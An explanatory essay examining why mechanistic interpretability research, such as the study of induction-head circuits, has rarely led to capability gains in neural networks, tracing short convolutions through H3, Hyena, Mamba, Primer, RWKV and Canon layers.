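# Why mechanistic understanding of neural networks has rarely made them more capable

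## What is mechanistic understanding, and what counts as a capability gain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by tracing the internal computations that produce it. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Researchers have at least partly worked out how some networks repeat a phrase, pick the right name to finish a sentence, or add numbers, but AI developers credit few improvements in their models to this work.

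Developers did not need to understand neural networks' mechanisms to build them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design a training process through which the network learns its abilities, and that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

### How a transformer learns and computes

A language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training starts from random values for the adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights. The network processes a passage, and the training program compares its output with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A probability of one quarter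 costs 1.39, and a probability of one half costs 0.69. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and the program moves every weight a small step (of size η) downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Developers repeat this step, called gradient descent, over enormous quantities of text. If the network ends up with a rule for copying or arithmetic, that is because weights that implement the rule lower the loss, not because anyone wrote it in.

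Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small and 96 in the later GPT-3. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and perceptrons both add their output to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel through which later components can read whatever earlier ones have added. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the current position into a score for every token in its vocabulary,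 and the scores into probabilities.

An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to that point. It scores how well each key matches the query by multiplying the two number by number and summing the products. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A head "attends to" a position when that position gets a large share.

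A network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, such as the vectors, queries and keys.

### How researchers establish a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads, or finer-grained units inside the activations, and whose edges are the information flowing between them. A proposed circuit is a guess until someone tests it by changing parts of the network and seeing how its behavior changes.

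Ablation is the cruder way to interfere. A researcher removes a part by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what the network can no longer do. But a part may matter for many reasons at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome". The activations reflect that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and damage to any of this information could make the answer wrong.

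Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The same procedure would locate where the network represents the language if the researcher replaced the Louvre sentence with an Italian version of the Colosseum one.

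*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard measure of the result, which is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose the network's score for "Paris" is 4 points below its score for "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt and 4 points above it on the Louvre prompt. If a patch raises "Paris" to 2 points above "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt, it has closed 6 of the 8 points, or 75 per cent.

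Pasting activations from a run where the behaviour occurs into a run where it doesn't tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and pasting the other way tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs two heads together, restoring one alone does nothing, while breaking either one ruins it. If either head is enough by itself, breaking one does nothing, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Some real networks have this kind of redundancy, with backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual one. In one set of measurements, these backups made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so disabling an important head can make it look minor.

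Zhao counts a circuit as well supported only when several findings agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler stand-in for the circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. Circuits rarely meet all of these criteria. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Circuit-level understanding means knowing which parts of a network carry out a computation and how, with interventions to confirm it. In practice, it nearly always leaves some of the behaviour unexplained.

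### A worked example: the induction head

The best-studied circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. If token A is followed by token B in a text, and A later appears again, the sensible guess for the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no perceptrons make this guess by the following steps.

1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies across information about the token there. The vector at B now carries a mark meaning "A came before me".
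2. At the second A, a head in the second layer (the induction head) computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the marks, so the key at B's position matches the query and B gets a large share of attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B from that position into the vector at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The circuit needs at least two layers because a head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and until the first head adds the information, the vector at B contains nothing about what preceded it. The circuit also doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are. When Elhage and colleagues gave the network a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, the induction heads still attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics of language are useless there.

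Several later experiments support the account. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads appeared in the same short window. One-layer models showed neither change. In the small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, so their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there rests mainly on correlation. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of a simplified copying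 task, found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, both emerging just as the loss fell.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether the later head depends on the earlier one by removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, an openly available model. Accuracy on a synthetic copying test fell from 4.05 per cent to zero, while removing random heads gave 4.40 per cent. OLMo 1B showed the same pattern. The evidence from the third model, OLMoE, is weaker, because removing random heads also cut its accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent when the previous-token heads were removed. All three models started from very low accuracy, so these results are only supporting evidence.

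Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Freezing the outputs of the five known induction heads at their averages removed 60.8 per cent of that improvement. Freezing a group of thirty heads that includes those five removed 94.7 per cent, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random groups of the same size. Most of the other twenty-five heads have almost no effect when tested one at a time. So even for the circuit that researchers know best, in a small and old model, the textbook three-step account explains less than two thirds of the behaviour.

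### Three kinds of knowledge that people run together

Induction heads are an example of circuit-level understanding. Much of what AI researchers know about networks is of other kinds, so any count of how often "understanding" has improved models depends heavily on which kinds the term covers.

Another sort is the internal regularity, a recurring pattern in a network's activations or weights that someone notices without tracing the circuit behind it. In GPT-2 small, two of the 768 positions in the residual stream, numbers 138 and 447, hold far larger values than the typical position, and they can be found by measuring size alone. When Wang deleted them, the model lost 57.5 per cent of its copying advantage and its loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2, which is severe damage. But in GPT-2 large, deleting the two largest positions made the copying advantage 19 per cent bigger, and the regularity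 alone does not explain why. Elhage and colleagues also saw that heads with nothing to match tend to attend to the first token of the text, as a kind of resting position. An engineer could use either pattern without knowing what computation it serves.

General insight into how networks learn is another category, and it doesn't require examining a network's internals. Scaling laws are the clearest case. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D. Zhao works through an example in which the avoidable part of the loss is A·N^(−1/2) + B·D^(−1/4), where A and B are constants and the compute budget fixes the product N·D. The loss is then lowest when N grows as the cube root of the budget and D as its two-thirds power, so a developer with eight times the compute should train a model twice as large on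 four times as much text. The developer can use this result to get a better model from the same compute without knowing anything about heads or circuits.

Someone who counts scaling laws as understanding will conclude that understanding improves AI all the time, while someone who counts only circuits will find few cases, even though the two may agree on all the facts. Borderline cases are harder to classify, because a researcher sometimes traces a circuit and then uses only a loose lesson from it, such as "copying needs two steps".

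### What counts as a gain, and how much credit knowledge deserves

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, including improved network design. This definition is reasonable for a field with practical aims, but awkward for asking whether understanding leads to better networks, because it counts better design as one of the signs of understanding. Testing a proposed circuit by intervening on the network avoids this circularity, since the circuit can pass whether or not anyone builds anything with it.

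A capability gain is better performance for the same data and compute, or the same performance for less. This excludes improvements that come only from using more of either. A larger model trained on more text usually does better, and so does a model that gets more attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.2, then ten attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, but they use ten times the compute. A training algorithm that reaches a lower loss with the same model size and amount of data counts as a gain, as does a layer that achieves the old loss with less computation. As Zhao notes, two datasets with equal numbers of tokens can differ a lot in quality and repetition, so matching token counts isn't enough to make the data the same. Using knowledge of a network to monitor it or make it more polite may be valuable,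 but it isn't a capability gain unless it also improves performance relative to the data and compute used.

Knowledge can be linked to a gain with different strengths. It inspired a change if it gave someone the idea, and the change would stand just as well if the knowledge turned out to be wrong. It guided a change if it narrowed the search, for instance by telling an engineer to test only layers that mix neighbouring tokens, while experiments picked the winner. It dictated a change if the details of the design follow from the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues supply a clean example of the last. An induction head needs keys that reflect the preceding token, so they built that into the network directly, replacing each key k with a blend of itself and its predecessor:

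new key at position j = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With this "smeared key", one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Olsson and colleagues made the change to test their theory of induction heads, not to build a better product. Whether the idea influenced later model designers is a separate question.

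A strong link between a piece of knowledge and a gain still doesn't settle how much the knowledge was worth. Counterfactual credit is the part of a gain that would not have come, or would have come later, without that knowledge. Suppose engineers derive a change from a circuit that cuts training costs by 10 per cent, and others trying variants at random would have found the same change six months later. Knowledge of the circuit then deserves credit for six months of the 10 per cent saving. If other engineers were already using the change, it deserves none. Knowledge that only loosely inspired a change can deserve more credit if nobody else would have had the idea for a decade. Nobody can rerun history, so estimates of counterfactual credit rely on indirect evidence, mainly whether other people reached the same design without the knowledge.

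There are five possible explanations for why studying circuits has led to so few capability gains, and more than one may be right. General methods may overtake whatever people build in by hand as computing power grows. Training may already find the circuits that researchers describe, so building them into a network adds little. Training many variants and keeping the best scorer may take less work than understanding any one of them. Researchers' understanding may still be too incomplete to build with, even where experiments have confirmed a circuit. Or the benefits may take years to reach working models.

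## How rare are the gains?

Nobody has counted the improvements to AI models that came from tracing circuits. The closest study covers a much broader body of research and counts citations and opinions rather than improvements to models.

### What citations and surveys show

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested the complaint that research into how language models work has little effect on how people build them. They mapped 786,376 citations among 185,384 papers. These were the papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on natural language processing (the branch of AI concerned with text), along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them. The researchers also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability.

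The category "interpretability and analysis" covers any work that aims to understand a language system's behaviour or inner workings more deeply. It includes circuit tracing, but also studies that vary the examples in a prompt without looking inside the model. Survey respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences on their own work, and only five of those were about mechanistic interpretability.

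The broad field of interpretability is well cited. A random interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has more citations than a random machine translation paper 57.1 per cent of the time. Among conference papers whose subfield is known for certain, 63 per cent of the citations to interpretability work came from other subfields. But people cite papers for many reasons. Semantic Scholar, which supplied the data, automatically labels each citation as background, use of a method or comparison of results. Researchers cite the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background, and the best-known papers from other subfields mostly for their methods.

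Mosbach and colleagues give no figure for how often citing papers credit interpretability with a change to a model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarises their study as showing that most citations do not credit interpretability with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. The study's citation labels can't show this, because a "background" label doesn't reveal what the citing researchers went on to build.

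Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed a new method, which Mosbach and colleagues count as evidence against the claim that interpretability never influences modelling. That seems right, but proposing a method is far from making a network more capable. Their examples are of two kinds, neither of which needed a circuit. Methods for prompting models with worked examples built on an analysis of why such examples help, and methods for reducing social bias built on datasets for measuring stereotypes.

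Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, Semantic Scholar marked 22 as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. They also found that pre-training and architecture, where one would first look for capability gains, came up less often among the influenced papers than bias and reasoning did.

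Most survey respondents thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. Seventy-two per cent called it very important for work on bias and 63 per cent for work on reasoning, but 31 per cent said it was not important at all for engineering large language models. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that the researchers may be judging the average paper while outsiders have read only the famous ones.

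In 2025 the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on "actionable" interpretability, meaning work that helps someone make a decision or change something outside the field. Orgad and colleagues report that for 21.8 per cent of the submissions, at least one reviewer flagged the paper as insufficiently actionable. The share across the whole literature is probably higher, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on exactly this subject, though one reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper. The other 78.2 per cent did not necessarily improve a model, since Orgad and colleagues also count a paper as actionable if it helps a doctor decide when to trust a diagnosis or a regulator audit a system. Their general conclusion that the successes they describe make up a relatively small fraction of the literature is more useful here.

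### The challenge to name one advance

The argument over capability gains has mostly taken place in essays and forum threads. In 2023 Nate Soares, who researches the risks of advanced AI, asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities in a post titled *Request*. A commenter replied that safety and capabilities research are hard to separate, since good interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which are "known to be very useful for capability progress". Another commenter asked for "one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance" that transparency research had decisively influenced. He wrote that the field's track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities".

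The challenger was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who posts as Dan H. If studying a network's insides makes it safer without making it stronger, the lack of capability gains counts in the research's favour, so he did not mean the challenge as a criticism of interpretability. The best answer in the thread was Hyena Hierarchy, which presents a design for handling long texts and cites the work on induction heads. The person who suggested it added that the design might not work as well as claimed.

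Two years later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommended spending less on it. Its evidence, however, concerns whether explanations hold up and help with safety. In one case, a months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, located a group of neurons involved in one task, but those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. That is a reason to doubt the explanation, but it doesn't show how many model improvements have come from sound explanations.

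Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford who works on interpretability, thinks the sceptics have the record wrong. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls the perception that interpretability doesn't lead to improvements "unfair" and says that one could draw up a very long list of successes. The cases he actually names, sorted by the knowledge involved and by how strongly it shaped the change, look like this:

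| Improvement | What researchers knew | Kind of knowledge | Link to the change | Capability gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better image classifier (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) | Which patterns each filter responded to | Internal regularity | Guided | Yes |
| The state space models H3 and BASED | Induction heads | Circuit | At least inspired | Yes, on Potts's account |
| Better steering of language models | How to match a network's internals to a proposed algorithm | Method for testing circuits | Guided | Not by itself |
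| Register tokens in vision transformers | Outlier activations | Internal regularity | Guided | Yes |
| Changes prompted by outlier values and attention sinks | Recurring extremes in activations and attention | Internal regularity | Varies | In some cases |
| New ways of encoding word order | Why the old encoding failed on long texts | Mostly general insight | Guided | Yes |

Zeiler and Fergus's work is the strongest example in Potts's favour. They studied AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off the deep learning boom, with a technique that turned a layer's activity back into a picture. The pictures showed that the first layer's filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer had artefacts caused by the first layer's large steps across the image. Zeiler and Fergus therefore shrank the filters from 11 pixels wide to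 7 and halved the step from 4 pixels to 2, which gave them a state-of-the-art classifier. Someone trying a range of filter sizes would probably have found similar settings before long, which limits how much credit the understanding deserves, but it clearly came before the improvement.

That meets Hendrycks's challenge as he worded it, if looking at filters counts as transparency research. Barez and colleagues include it in the history of mechanistic interpretability, though they note that it predates the term. But Zeiler and Fergus saw that something looked wrong and fixed it without tracing how later layers used the patterns or establishing a circuit through interventions.

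The induction head is the only specific circuit in the table, and how much it contributed to state space models (networks that carry a running summary of the text forward) depends on the details of those designs. The steering work comes from causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Steering changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in some direction, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's performance. The work on register tokens, attention sinks and outlier values began when someone noticed something odd inside a network, much like the two oversized positions in GPT-2 small.

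The word-order example has the least to do with circuit analysis. Early transformers attached a separate label to each position in the text, so a model trained on 2,000 positions had no useful label for the 2,001st. Researchers worked out why this failed and designed position encodings that work on longer texts, which helped make today's long context windows possible. Potts says that interpretability guided this work only "in a broad sense".

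So the number of successes depends on what counts as interpretability. If only findings about specific circuits count, one of the six entries qualifies. Including internal regularities raises the total to four, and including general insight raises it to five. Potts goes further and argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that even informal analysis mixed with intuition is interpretability work. Under that definition, interpretability is behind nearly all progress in AI, but only because almost any improvement would qualify. Potts also complains, fairly, that some sceptics define the field too narrowly. They treat interpretability as pure analysis and assign the work of improving the model to another field, so by their definition interpretability can never improve anything.

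Orgad and colleagues give another example that tests the definitions. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected what a model learned. Agia and colleagues (2025) used them to find demonstrations that were making robots perform worse, and reached state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original training data. This is a capability gain, since the robots did better on less data. But influence functions trace a behaviour to its training data without showing how the network computes it. The case is therefore evidence that interpretability can improve capabilities, but not that understanding circuits can.

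### How the record could mislead

The public record may omit some gains. Companies are the best placed to make useful findings, and they have commercial reasons to keep them secret. As Orgad and colleagues point out, most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on most of the strongest models. Some researchers may also hold back on principle. In the post that started the argument with Hendrycks, Soares encouraged people to study how AI systems work, preferably within a network whose members commit not to use their insights to advance capabilities until they understand what they are doing.

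Mosbach and colleagues could not have seen much of this. Only one of their 138 respondents was a practitioner who did no research, and they acknowledge that their results reflect influence on research more than on industry. They also built their graph outwards from two conferences, which leaves out much work from the larger machine learning conferences and from blogs, including Anthropic's, where a lot of circuit research first appears.

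But companies keep all sorts of improvements secret, including those from better data and from trial and error. Secrecy would make circuits look unusually unproductive only if companies hid circuit-based gains more often than other gains. They might, given the safety worries, but nobody has shown that they do.

Engineers can also use an idea without citing it. Someone who has picked up the idea that copying takes two steps, for example, may design a layer accordingly without mentioning the source. Among survey respondents who don't work on interpretability, 60 per cent said that it gives them research ideas and 65 per cent that it changes their picture of what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on their work. The citation data are also incomplete, because Mosbach and colleagues had to use a program to guess the subfield of most papers in their graph, and in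 a hand-checked sample it recognised only 42 per cent of the interpretability papers.

Some errors also overstate the field's contribution. Authors sometimes cite a finding out of courtesy, or because it explains well a design they reached by trying variants. Readers often can't tell whether the finding led to the design, because a paper may present the mechanism first even if the design came first. Hyena Hierarchy came up in the forum thread because it cites a lot of interpretability research. Those citations show that its authors had read the research but leave open whether they needed it.

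*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of ways to act on mechanistic findings, describes "tangible improvements" in alignment, capability and efficiency. Such a list of successes can show that gains exist, but not how often people tried and got nothing. A real gain may also be smaller than a simpler method would have produced. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods.

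Secrecy and uncited use could hide cases that nobody outside a company knows about, while generous credit exaggerates the handful that everyone quotes. These errors don't cancel neatly, so it seems much safer to say there have been few gains than none.

### Rare compared with what?

Most ideas for improving neural networks fail, whatever their source. When Google researchers retrained dozens of published changes to the transformer under shared conditions in 2021, most made no meaningful difference. Orgad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that improvements still came largely from trial and error, and warned that a success may not scale or carry over to a new domain. A short list of lasting gains from circuits would be surprising only if other sources of ideas succeeded more often per attempt, and nobody seems to have measured how often changes derived from circuits succeed.

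The significance of a lack of successes depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty proposed changes lasts, whatever its source. If researchers had tested 20 changes derived from circuits, the chance that none would last would be 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so a lack of successes would mean very little. If they had tested 200, the chance would be 0.98^200, or just under 2 per cent, and a lack of successes would be strong evidence that circuits are a worse source of ideas than most.

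The true number of attempts is probably nearer the low end. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often propose no action based on their findings, and that some of those that do never test it. The field is also fairly small. Interpretability and analysis, broadly defined, made up about 7 per cent of the conference papers that Mosbach and colleagues sorted by subfield. If every subfield produced lasting improvements in proportion to its papers, about one in fifteen of those improvements would come from interpretability of any kind, and far fewer from work on circuits.

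Gains could be rare because researchers seldom attempt them or because most attempts fail, and each would have a different explanation. If trying things takes less effort than understanding them, engineers will seldom derive a change from a circuit, and there will be few attempts to count. If training already finds the circuits unaided, researchers could make many attempts and see most of them add nothing.

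An ordinary failure rate would still disappoint the field's advocates, because they expect understanding to beat guesswork. Potts writes that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products", and Orgad and colleagues hope that interpretability will narrow the range of architectures worth testing. If they are right, changes derived from a known mechanism should succeed more often than changes picked by hunch. If circuit research had the same one-in-fifty success rate as everyone else, it would be no less useful than other research, but knowing the mechanism would not have helped anyone choose which changes to try.

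## Did the discovery of induction heads improve later models?

Induction heads are the only specific circuit on Potts's list of successes, and models whose papers cite them are often given as examples of circuit research making AI more capable. Many of those models contain a short convolution, a layer that takes little compute and mixes each token's representation with those of the few tokens before it. An induction head needs this mixing because it attends to a token that came right after an earlier copy of the current one. Several groups developed short convolutions in different ways, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much knowing about the circuit helped.

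### The smeared-key experiment

The smeared key of Olsson and colleagues replaces each key k(j) with s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1), where each attention head learns its own value of s. This gives a single layer the information about preceding tokens that it would otherwise lack.

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. The query for A scores 10 against A's own key and 0 against any other token's key. In an ordinary one-layer model, the head attends to the earlier A, but the vector there holds nothing about what came next. If training settles on a share of 0.2, the key at B becomes one fifth B's own and four fifths A's, so it scores 8, while the key at the earlier A scores at most 2. B then gets about 400 times as much attention as the earlier A, so the head can copy B using one layer instead of two.

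Olsson and colleagues worked out beforehand what different theories predicted. If induction heads were the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement they otherwise lack. If the heads were one source among several, deeper models might get part of the improvement early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did improve, and deeper ones improved earlier. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, but warned against strong inferences about large models, which may also have other mechanisms.

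The change worked, but it is not clear that it made the model more capable, because the experiment measured when in-context learning appeared, not how much compute the change would save in a finished model.

### From H3 to Mamba

The designers who cited induction heads were mostly trying to replace attention, which is expensive on long texts. A head compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. A state space model avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size, h, through the text. At each token x it updates the summary and reads an output y from it:

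h(t) = A · h(t−1) + B · x(t)

y(t) = C · h(t)

A controls how much of the old summary the model keeps, B how it adds the new token, and C what it reads out. The update is linear, so a token from k steps back always contributes C·Aᵏ·B·x to the output. A computer can therefore process a whole training passage at once instead of step by step. When the model generates text, it uses only the latest summary, so the computation for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

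Because A and B are the same for every token, the model can't give one token more room in the summary than another. It also has no direct way to look back for a match. Researchers expose these weaknesses with a synthetic task called associative recall, which an induction head solves easily. The model reads a list of pairs followed by one of the keys, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and has to answer 3.

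Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed the state space model H3, presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), with this task in mind. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the paper, quotes them as saying that their sketch of a two-layer attention model that can solve associative recall was "inspired by the construction of" Olsson and colleagues. H3 also introduced a component called a shift-SSM, which led to the short convolutions in many later models.

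*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) presents a successor to H3 that replaces the running summary with very long convolutions and applies short ones to its equivalents of queries, keys and values. Its acknowledgement is the most generous, listing research on "mechanistic understanding of Transformers" among the things without which the work "would not have been possible". But the same sentence cites two papers on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. Grokking has no obvious bearing on Hyena's design, so the sentence looks more like general thanks to a field than a record of where the short convolutions came from.

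Hyena's designers, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, were more specific in a blog post a few months later. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* explained that earlier substitutes for attention could not detect local changes in a sequence. It credited the designers of another model, RWKV, with fixing this, presented Hyena's short convolutions as a generalisation of that fix, and called smeared keys "a similar idea". It also reported tests on associative recall with 10, 50 and 100 different symbols, where a version of Hyena that used less compute fell further behind as the number of symbols grew.

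*Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, keeps the short convolution and adds "selective" updates, in which the quantities that play the role of A and B depend on the current token, so the model can store an important token and ignore a filler word. On a toy induction task, Mamba handled much longer sequences than it was trained on. It still can't copy arbitrarily long text, because its fixed-size summary eventually fills up, whereas a transformer keeps every token.

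Induction heads had less influence on the later models in this line. The circuit guided H3's design, but it was only one of several inspirations for Hyena. Mamba uses a component from H3, but its main new idea, selection, addresses a different problem, the limits of a fixed linear update.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on the case study that as far as he knew, no real capability advance had come from designs that credited interpretability, and especially none that persisted as models grew. After reading the Mamba paper, he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. He also thought his earlier case against such work ever improving frontier models had become substantially weaker. But he doubted that interpretability had "that much Shapley here". The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each contributor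 credit for what it adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Chan gave two reasons, though he said he wasn't very sure: people had long studied models on toy tasks, and Mamba's designers hadn't even used the induction measurements that Olsson and colleagues introduced.

Someone replied that state space models could have reached the same point without any interpretability research, and that "inspired by" is not a quantitative claim. The second point is fair. The first is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle much, since people could eventually have invented almost anything by another route. It is more useful to ask how long the other route would have taken, and there is some evidence about this for short convolutions.

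Chan's remark about scale is out of date in one respect, because large working models now use these newer layers, though they also keep attention. Falcon-H1, with 32 billion weights, combines attention with Mamba-2. Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, which also uses a short convolution modelled on H3's.

### Primer found the convolution by search

In September 2021, six months before the smeared-key experiment, a group at Google published *Primer* (So et al., 2021), a transformer with short convolutions on its queries, keys and values. They found the design through an evolutionary search, not by studying circuits. A program made random changes to the basic operations in the transformer's code, trained each variant and bred new ones from the better ones.

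The search started from copies of the ordinary transformer, because 78 per cent of random programs of the same length couldn't train for more than five minutes. The aim was to find the model with the lowest prediction error after 24 hours of training on one Google TPUv2 chip. So and colleagues dropped weak candidates early and used seven hours of training as a stand-in for 24, which cut the average time per candidate to about 1.1 hours. They tested about 25,000 candidates, which would take roughly three years on a single chip, then retrained the best 100.

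The winning program multiplied some vectors by −1.12, which made no difference, and shared weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt performance. To find the useful changes, So and colleagues had to take the program apart. Two changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of a simple function inside the perceptrons, and the other adds a convolution over three tokens to each head's queries, keys and values.

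With 500 million weights, Primer matched a standard Google transformer using 4.2 times less compute. With 1.9 billion, it needed about a third of the compute of a transformer similar to one of the GPT-3 models. These savings come from the whole design, not the convolution alone, and the squaring was the more effective of the two main changes, according to So and colleagues.

Primer's convolution includes the smeared key as a special case. For each coordinate of a key, it learns three weights, w₀, w₁ and w₂:

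new k(j) = w₀ · k(j) + w₁ · k(j−1) + w₂ · k(j−2)

A smeared key is the special case in which the learned weights are w₀ = s, w₁ = 1 − s and w₂ = 0 in every coordinate. The search therefore produced a more general version of the change that Olsson and colleagues derived from the circuit, and it did so before anyone had published a description of induction heads.

If either the search or the circuit would have been enough to produce the change, removing one would have made no difference, so a counterfactual calculation gives neither any credit. The Shapley value gives each half. But both calculations assume that designers who lacked one source would have used the other, which isn't obvious here. The convolutions in Mamba and its relatives follow H3, not Primer, and at least one later researcher who worked on this kind of layer hadn't heard of Primer when he first released his results.

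### Token shift and Canon layers

RWKV, the model that Hyena's designers credited, is another attempt to get a transformer's quality at a lower cost. Its version of local mixing is called token shift. *The Evolution of RWKV* (2024) gives the formula, in which μ is a trainable parameter:

shifted x(t) = μ · x(t) + (1 − μ) · x(t−1)

Token shift blends the vectors from which the model computes its keys rather than the keys themselves, but the difference is small. The model multiplies a vector by a matrix W to get a key, and W·(μ·x(t) + (1 − μ)·x(t−1)) equals μ·W·x(t) + (1 − μ)·W·x(t−1). If μ is a single number, token shift therefore gives exactly the smeared key. RWKV also uses token shift in other parts of the model.

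Whether token shift counts as an independent discovery depends on its date. The main paper, *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues), came out in May 2023, more than a year after smeared keys. Poli and colleagues describe the paper as a collection of insights that the RWKV team already had, so token shift must be somewhat older than the paper. But we can't tell from the paper's date alone whether the idea came before or after March 2022, and without an earlier date, token shift is much weaker evidence than Primer.

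In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu (2025) developed Canon layers by training small models on five synthetic tasks, such as following a chain of links through a long list, and comparing how quickly different designs learned each skill. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of that vector and the three before it, with separate weights for every coordinate. Allen-Zhu inserted these layers at up to four points in each transformer layer, including before the perceptron, where earlier designs rarely had similar layers.

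The argument for Canon layers starts from the same two steps as an induction head. When token B follows token A, information about A must first be carried into B's position, because a token can only receive information from earlier ones. A later layer can then find it there. Allen-Zhu calls using attention to move information such a short distance "shooting a bird with a cannon". In a test that required recall over 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough for a two-layer transformer or for one layer with Canon. Olsson and colleagues would have predicted this result, though Allen-Zhu arrived at the argument by reasoning about the architecture rather than by tracing a trained network.

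Canon isn't a fully independent discovery either. Allen-Zhu traces the idea partly to his own earlier experiment, in which averaging nearby tokens did surprisingly well. But he took the particular convolution from Mamba and gated linear attention (a related design), which got it from H3, and he used software that H3's developers had written. Canon therefore derives partly from the work on induction heads.

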